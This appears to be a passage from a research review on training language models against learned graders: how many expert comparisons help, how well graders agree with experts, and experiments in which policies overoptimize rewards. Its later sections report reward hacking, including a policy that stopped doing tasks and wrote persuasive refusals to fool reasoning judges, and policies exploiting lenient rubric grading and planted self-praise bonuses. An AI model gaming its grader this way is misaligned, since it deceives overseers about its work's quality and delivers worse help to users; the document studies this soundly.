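The developer could probably do better by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. With fewer than 10,000 comparisons, a standard sorting procedure can rank 1,000 responses if the judge is consistent, whereas comparing every pair can rank only 141. The ceiling seems to remain, because a response that nobody has judged still looks average whatever the earlier answers were. A developer who has to wait for each answer before asking the next question also loses the benefit of working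 in batches.

### A test with a simulated judge

Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the judge and treated its scores as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chat site, about a third of them on coding, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, each reward model chose the best of N responses, and they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N.

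The peak gain rose almost exactly in line with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between the ten values of M, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With error-free labels, the √(log M) curve explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation for all three model sizes and for a second optimization method, which reweights the outputs by their predicted reward. When the judge's answers were drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels, the curve still explained between 94.7% and 96.3%.

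The experiment does not determine the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest model, log M fits about as well as its square root (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6, and one plotted against the other is nearly a straight line. With the two larger models and clean labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The difference matters little for a developer's budget, because on either curve each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

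Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on the 128 new prompts, because no comparison included a response to any of them. Even on the training prompts, it predicts a gain of at most 0.56σ, because each response appeared in only one pair and the better of two random draws is on average σ/√π above the mean. The reward models did better because a neural network applies what it learns from one response to others, an effect the theory represents only through p. The experiment therefore supports the curve more than the reasoning behind it.

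It also leaves out much of what makes expert grading hard. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. The results don't show what happens with fewer comparisons per prompt, which is what an expert would probably supply. The judge was a model with a stable standard, the reward model chose among finished responses, and nobody trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues also examined the gold rewards for four prompts and found them not quite normal, with fewer very good responses than a normal distribution implies.

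### What a judge knows without labels

The ceiling counts only the information in the comparisons. Each answer to "which is better?" carries at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons carry at most 1,250 bytes, about as much as 200 words of plain text. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) apply this kind of counting to a model close to Aouad and colleagues'. A learned reward in their model cannot contain more information about the designer's true preferences than the designer has sent. They prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a reward does worse than an untrained policy unless the designer has supplied a prohibitive amount of information. But they also prove that even a small amount can be useful if something limits how hard the agent optimizes, as the KL limit does in Aouad and colleagues' model.

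Both papers assume that rewards are independent, so that learning the value of one output reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outputs fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that about as much information is still required, but they also assume that outputs in the same group are reachable in the same circumstances. The independence assumption is least plausible for a language model trained on a great deal of human writing about good and bad work.

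*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how few human comparisons such a model may need. Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge pairs of responses without any labels, agreed with the verdicts in the RewardBench2 benchmark 74.4% of the time. Given a rubric drawn from 70 human comparisons, it agreed 80.9% of the time. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons reached 78.2%.

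A language model writes the rubric by looking at one comparison at a time and proposing criteria that would explain the human choice. It applies the criteria to the same pair and revises them up to ten times if the result differs from the human choice. A selection step keeps the criteria that overlap least. After 70 comparisons, new criteria added almost nothing, and about 60 criteria remained.

The 70 comparisons account for only part of the rubric judge's accuracy. A judging prompt that other researchers wrote by hand, with no comparisons from this dataset, brought the same model to 78.9%. A reward model of similar size, built on Meta's Llama and also trained on millions of comparisons, reached 86.5%, so a large dataset can still produce a more accurate judge. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark also doesn't show how accurate a judge remains when a policy trains against it. In one small test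 of this, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rubric judge's choices. On one chat benchmark it did about as well as a model trained on a conventional reward model's choices (54.2% against 55.1%), and better after a correction for style (57.0% against 50.3%).

Aouad and colleagues' model can include prior knowledge of this kind with a small change. Suppose a judge can predict a share s of the variation in gold reward before it sees any labels, and the rest is unrelated to its prediction. The argument that limits the gain by K then applies only to the predictable part, and a policy can gain up to σ√(2sK) without labels. At the divergence of a best-of-5,400 choice, a judge that predicts half the variation allows a gain of up to 2.8σ, slightly more than 10,000 comparisons allow in the table. One that predicts a quarter allows up to 1.9σ. These figures are optimistic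 because they treat the judge's errors as random, while training will push the policy toward errors it can exploit.

The share is probably smallest in the fields where developers most want experts. Xie and colleagues warn that a rubric drawn from general chat may miss what matters in a specialized field, and that even with a good rubric, a judge is limited by its underlying model's abilities.

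## Agreement tests: how closely learned graders match experts

A learned grader can replace an expert only to the extent that it predicts the expert's judgment. Developers usually check this before training starts by having experts and the grader judge the same outputs and comparing the verdicts. In a test of this kind, the rate at which GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts was within about five percentage points of the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

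### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement makes a grader look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert checks 100 answers against a criterion and marks 80 of them as meeting it. The grader also marks 80, but not the same 80. The two still agree on at least 60 answers, even if they never agree on which ones fail.

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met |
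|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 72 | 8 |
| Grader: not met | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 answers. But two judges who each picked 80 answers at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the grader gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

The other common measure, F1, is calculated separately for "met" and "not met" verdicts. For "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the expert confirms, recall is the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that the grader finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the example, both are 72/80, so F1 is 0.90. For "not met", both are 12/20, so F1 is 0.60. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.75.

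A grader that marked every answer as "met" would reach an F1 of 0.89 for "met", but a kappa of 0 and a macro F1 of 0.44. An F1 of 0.90 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the expert says "met". When the grader and the expert say "met" equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so studies that report kappa can be roughly compared with studies that report macro F1.

### Physicians in HealthBench

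OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, the 2025 medical benchmark that Ye and colleagues used for training. The physicians' rubrics add or subtract up to 10 points for each criterion. To test its model grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The test covered 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, whereas most of the benchmark's criteria apply to only one.

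Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the public data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Almost every case had exactly two physicians, and they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree by chance on about 65% of cases. The kappa between physicians is therefore roughly 0.36.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, or a kappa of about 0.42 by the conversion above. The physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model therefore matched a physician about as well as another physician would. This is a weak guarantee, because agreement among the physicians was closer to chance than to full agreement.

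Selecting physicians more carefully would not help much, because a physician's strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% mostly to physicians reacting differently to particular cases. This probably overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses.

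They also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Features such as length and wording did slightly better than guessing (0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and numerical representations of the whole text did no better than guessing. A developer who wanted to use the model grader for clear cases and save the experts for contested ones would have trouble telling the two kinds apart. Physicians agreed most on clearly good or clearly bad responses, although part of this pattern follows from how the study measured quality. GRPO compares a policy's outputs for a single prompt, which are often close in quality.

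### Rubric graders and the policies they train

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, measured both how well a grader agrees with experts and how good a policy it produces. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and kept another 500 for testing. Their method shows the policy parts of the rubric at first, then gradually withdraws them.

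The grader answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the points for the criteria met divided by the total positive points. For example, a rubric for introducing reinforcement learning gives 3 points for clear structure and 6 for explaining the key elements, and subtracts 7 for confusing the environment with the reward. An answer that does all three earns (3 + 6 − 7) / 9 = 0.22, while one that is clearly structured but explains nothing earns 0.33.

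Zhou and colleagues compared five graders with expert verdicts on 940 criteria, then trained a policy with each. GPT-4.1 scored the trained policies on two medical benchmarks, shown in the last columns. The untrained policy scored 23.4 on HealthBench and 48.0 on LLMEval-Med.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | F1 | HealthBench after training | LLMEval-Med after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
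| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The weakest grader produced the weakest policy, but otherwise kappa predicted policy performance poorly. Two graders with a kappa of 0.74 produced policies 7.7 points apart on HealthBench, while raising kappa from 0.74 to 0.80 could leave the score unchanged. Random variation in training may account for part of the difference, since the comparison has only one score per grader. Kappa also counts every criterion equally, whereas the reward gives a 10-point criterion ten times the weight of a 1-point one.

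The 30B grader cut scoring time from 60 seconds per step to 18, but performance fell by 7.5 points, almost a quarter of the 33-point gain, a loss Zhou and colleagues call slight. A developer who compared only the graders' kappas, 0.74 and 0.76, would not have expected this loss.

A kappa of 0.76 is also surprisingly high, about twice the kappa between two physicians in HealthBench. The 940 criteria may have been easier to judge, or the experts may have settled their differences first. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often these experts agreed with one another, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the grader.

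Even at this level, errors on single criteria can change which response wins. If experts mark half the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.76 means the grader misjudges 12% of all criteria. Suppose a rubric has 11 criteria worth one point each, and response A truly meets eight of them while response B meets six. If its errors are independent, the grader scores A higher about 75% of the time, scores them equally 16% of the time, and scores B higher 9% of the time.

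Zhou and colleagues also trained with deliberately damaged rubrics. With ordinary rubric training and an intact rubric, the policy's score rose from 23.4 to 52.0. It reached only 43.2 when half of the criteria were deleted, 43.7 when vague criteria were added, and 46.8 when contradictory ones were added. Reversing the sign of every criterion reduced the score to 4.3, well below where it started. In the version of training used for the table above, deleting half of the criteria lowered the score by 8.3 points, compared with 11.1 for replacing the 32B grader with the 7B one. An expert who leaves out half of what matters can therefore do nearly as much damage as a poor grader, and testing agreement on the remaining criteria would not reveal the omission.

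### Proofs

Yang and colleagues trained ProofVerifier, a family of proof-checking models, on their partly automatic labels and tested it on 238 proofs with two human labels each. Training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version from 71.6% to 76.8% and that of the 32-billion version from 72.5% to 82.4%. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had helped label the training data, scored about 74.5%. On the Open Proof Corpus, the 32-billion version scored 81.3%, while two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time.

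The 8-billion version appears to have accepted correct proofs much more reliably than it rejected incorrect ones. Of the 238 proofs, 141 were correct, so a grader that accepted everything would score 59%. Yang and colleagues sorted the 97 incorrect proofs by type of error, and their figures imply that the model rejected only about 57% of them. To reach 76.8% overall, it must have accepted about 90% of the correct ones, which gives a kappa of only about 0.50. Before training, the same model rejected 44% of the incorrect proofs, so nearly all of the improvement came from catching more mistakes. The trained model still accepted more than four in ten incorrect proofs, and a policy can collect reward for each of them.

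Accuracy also depended on the test set. Yang and colleagues made versions of their test in other styles, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.5% on the textbook version and 58.2% on the maths-forum version. The Open Proof Corpus project had trained a model of the same size on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs. That model scored 82.0% on the project's own test but only 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' proofs, where the model it started from scored 71.6%. Expert labels had taught it to grade one collection of proofs accurately without making it better at checking proofs in general.

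### Grading against an expert's answer

Grading is much easier when an expert has already written the right answer. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 638,000 college-level exam questions, in subjects from medicine to law, with answers by experts in each field. They removed the multiple-choice options so that the policy had to answer in its own words. The grader reads the question, the expert's answer and the last line of the policy's response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch.

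The verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with a kappa above 0.88 on these questions and above 0.86 on school maths. Both judges were language models, which can make the same mistake, so this shows only that their verdicts are consistent, although it is often read as evidence that graders with a reference answer match experts. Mistakes are probably less common here than in open-ended grading because the task is close to comparing two short texts.

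The method also saves expert time, because one reference answer can be used to grade every output for that question, in every pass through the data and every later run. It extends automatic grading to questions that simple matching rules can't handle. Su and colleagues counted only 45.4% of the exam questions as having answers that a rule could verify. The size of the grader still mattered, as a policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter grader reached 62.7% on maths, compared with 58.8% for one trained with a 7-billion-parameter grader.

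Much expert work has no single answer to match. Two good legal memos on the same question may share few sentences and recommend different strategies. A grader using one of them as its reference would still have to judge which differences matter, though the reference was meant to supply that judgment.

### A benchmark for reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the harder public benchmarks that researchers use to compare reward models. It contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most prompts, the grader scores four responses and must give the highest score to the only good one, so guessing earns 25%. A separate set contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good grader should score all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer over another.

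The scores below come from the 2025 paper, so they leave out the stronger models released since. The average covers all six areas.

| Grader | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Maths | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (72B model judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (model judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
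| Claude Opus 4 (model judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked first, ahead of much larger general models. Results were worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, which a short program can check perfectly. Developers should use a verifier wherever one exists and a learned grader for the rest.

The benchmark provides little evidence of how closely graders agree with specialists. Two language models labeled responses for factual accuracy, and programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions. In another set, the bad responses were answers to a slightly altered prompt. These methods give clear right answers, which makes the benchmark reliable but leaves out the borderline professional work on which experts disagree.

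### What a single score leaves out

A grader that matched experts' verdicts perfectly would still lose some of what the experts know. The reward doesn't include the reasons for a verdict, and even a rubric keeps them separate only until the grader adds up the points. In mathematics, the verdict "correct" also leaves out other qualities that make a proof good. A reward for correctness alone gives a clear half-page argument the same score as six pages of equally correct calculation. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) scores proofs on qualities such as conciseness and simplicity, and notes that mathematicians may disagree about which of two proofs is more elegant.

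Expert judgments depend partly on information missing from the prompt. In HealthBench, physicians had labelled the prompts by type of uncertainty in a separate group decision. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked relevant context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the prompts would reduce disagreement, though the effect explains only about 3% of the variation. Physicians perhaps disagree more on incomplete prompts because each imagines a different patient. If so, a reward model trained on their verdicts learns a blend of these patients, with no information about which one each physician had in mind.

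Averaging experts' scores into a single number also hides their disagreement. If two experts give an answer 9 and two give it 1, the average is 5, the same as for an answer that all four consider mediocre. For a medical answer, such a split may mean that half the physicians think it is dangerous.

Comparisons don't always show how much better an output is, so they can also mislead when experts have different needs. Suppose 60 out of 100 lawyers rate a short memo 7 and a fully referenced one 6, while the other 40, who need the references for court, rate them 2 and 9. Sixty per cent prefer the short memo, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it higher, by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. But the average rating is 5.0 for the short memo and 7.2 for the referenced one. Training on this reward model would push the policy towards the short memo, even though it serves the lawyers worse overall. Collecting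 more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because about 60% would still favour the short memo.

Developers could keep the full distribution of verdicts for each output, as Borgohain and Mariathas recommend for benchmarks. That would require several experts per output, but HealthBench usually had two, so most of its disagreements are one-to-one splits. GRPO would still need a rule for turning the distribution into one number.

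### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness

Every test described here uses a fixed set of outputs, but in a training run the outputs depend on the policy. If the policy produces fewer correct outputs, a smaller share of those the grader accepts will be correct, even if its error rates stay the same. The smaller ProofVerifier accepts about 90% of correct proofs and 43% of incorrect ones. On its test set, where 59% of the proofs were correct, about three-quarters of the accepted proofs were correct. If a policy attempts harder problems and gets only 10% right, the same acceptance rates mean that only about 19% of the accepted proofs are correct, so most of the rewarded proofs are wrong. A correct proof is still more likely to earn a reward than an incorrect one, so training moves in the right direction on average, though with much more noise. But the policy can also learn which kinds of incorrect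 proof the grader accepts and write more of those, which raises the acceptance rate for incorrect proofs above 43%.

Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it trains. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted performance well when the reward model only chose the best of several outputs. The scores were also helpful for reinforcement learning, but a top score did not guarantee a good policy, because performance could fall sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built around individual users' preferences, claims that its scores are much more strongly linked to policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both output selection and training.

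The broadest test so far is less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They ranked the reward models by accuracy and by how much each improved the policy. The correlation between the two rankings stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another reward model stood in for the true judgment, so the results reflect a model's standard and not an expert's. Larger policies may also behave differently.

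Shang and colleagues' theory explains why a less accurate grader can train a better policy. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an output at each moment is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose an excellent output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the advantages are 1.82 and 1.62. Multiplying each by its output's probability makes the push on the mediocre output 89 times as strong as the push on the excellent one. The policy soon produces the mediocre output nearly every time, so it almost never samples the excellent one.

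If a grader wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, an accuracy test would penalize the ranking error. But then only the excellent output has a positive advantage, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent output is rare enough at the start. Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong score for an output that the policy almost never writes.

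Rubrics give credit for partly meeting the criteria, which can affect what a policy learns. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the one it had found easier at the start, but it learned both when only full success was rewarded. In other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing reward failed.

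Shang and colleagues also built a measure of accuracy that ignores ranking errors on outputs scoring below the policy's average, since training pushes the policy away from those anyway. It usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The calculation requires samples from the policy, which they took before training began. The figure goes out of date as the policy changes, and checking the grader against experts again would mean paying them to judge new outputs.

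## Experiments that train against a learned reward until it fails

Agreement tests find a grader's errors on existing outputs. To learn which errors a policy will exploit, researchers train against the grader for longer than a developer would want to and track the outputs' real quality with a separate judge. Using experts as that judge would cost too much because the researchers need measurements at many points in many runs, so nearly all of these experiments use a larger model instead.

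### A reward model in the expert's place

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the method for these experiments at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. For each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores, setting the starting policy's average to 0.

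They optimized with either PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO builds on, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger selection.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected a remark about potholes damaging cars, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises and then falls.

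### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If a policy keeps sampling until an output lands in some chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs therefore gives log 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n the formula is

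KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance.

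If a proxy's gold score peaks at n = 1,000, then d = √5.9 = 2.43 at the peak, β is α/4.86, and the gain is 1.22α. At n = 60,000, d is 3.16 and the gain is 3.16 × (α − 3.16α/4.86), or about 1.11α. The policy has written 60 times as many outputs, and the gain is 9% smaller. On the same curve, the whole gain would disappear only at about n = 50 billion. The formula is well supported up to n = 60,000, because Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results from there to 60,000.

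Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The fitted curve falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak, so if the gold score peaked at step 200, it would be back at its starting value by about step 540. Gao and colleagues caution that KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to get the same improvement. At equal proxy scores the methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

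### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies held up better under optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Even a small fall in β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. With α set to 1 for illustration, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. The improvement roughly followed the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each doubling helped by a similar amount.

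Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. With 2,000, their loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. At $202 per expert comparison, reaching the 2,000 threshold would cost a developer about $400,000, and 8,000 comparisons would cost $1.6 million. Today's models probably need fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, because they know more than the GPT-3 models of 2022, and Xie and colleagues' rubric judge improved with only 70. Past the threshold, more labels raised the gold score, though Aouad and colleagues found that the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

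Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started higher, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Across 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and thinking mode (on or off), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports higher gold scores with larger policies as well as larger judges. It warns against treating this as a general law, because it tested few sizes and didn't repeat runs with different random seeds.

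### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain a fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold score. Selecting outputs with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to be positive, so on average only two-thirds of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. But the gold score still rises on average whenever the proxy score does.

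Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better among the labelled outputs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. The stale reward models in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment failed in a similar way.

Later work reproduced the pattern with other models and methods. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same rise and fall with Meta's OPT models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as an approximate gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting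 for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### What the synthetic expert leaves out

The gold model always labels the same pair the same way, unlike GDPval's experts, who agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gold model and the proxies also belong to the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that the experiment can't reveal.

The experiment's larger omission is the gap between a person's verdict and what the person actually wants, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. The riddle shows how this gap arises, because the gold model scored the pothole remark above the correct answer, a sponge. The experiment measures how far a policy departs from the gold model's judgment, so any mistake in that judgment counts as quality.

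They also expected their curves to fail for policies capable of manipulating the grader, which they considered their own models too weak to do.

### Judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta (2026) saw such manipulation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated the 2022 design with newer models and general requests that no program can check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplied the gold scores, from 0 to 9. They trained model judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores from about 164,000 examples. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

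With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores fell sharply. With a larger judge, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but every run still ended with a poor gold score.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the policy had stopped doing the tasks. In the 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, it consistently declined the request and added text meant to convince a judge that declining was correct. The judge's instructions already included a rule against manipulative outputs, and rewriting the instructions to target this behaviour didn't help.

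The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 (85.2%).

Agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on a scale to 100, did not predict any of this:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during training |
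|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | fails to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | rises through deceptive outputs |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | rises through deceptive outputs |

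Gold scores collapsed for policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement. A developer who chose among these judges by agreement alone would have had no warning of either failure.

### Rubrics under training pressure

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy can exploit a rubric, whose specific criteria might make it harder to exploit than a single score. The researchers, working at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rechecked the grader's verdicts but gave no rewards.

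Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, weighted by points, all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. These figures probably underestimate the share of new points that were undeserved, since one checker's approval was enough to count a point as deserved.

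The graders made similar errors throughout. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. Each type accounted for roughly a third of the errors.

The result was the same on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader ended at 0.316 and was still improving.

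However, accurate grading did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three newer models compare medical answers from the original model and from the policy trained with the strong grader. The models favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

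The rubrics help explain the split, because about 90% of their points rewarded an answer for including something and less than 9% for avoiding something. A rubric's writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't easily list every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly.

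The judges without a rubric were also models, and each setup was run only once. But model judges usually rate longer answers higher, so that bias probably doesn't explain why they rated the original model's shorter answers higher.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the grader a known flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. They tested four such biases on each of two datasets, and a 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The policy's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

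The policy found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy did not exploit the two remaining biases because it hardly ever produced the favored features by chance, and that longer training might have uncovered them. A trial run of 60 steps would have missed all eight biases.

### What reduces the damage

A developer can train several reward models on the same labels and distrust any output on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two ways to do this, one that uses the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Under best-of-n, neither method showed any overoptimization, while a plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization, but eliminating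 it also required a small penalty on KL divergence.

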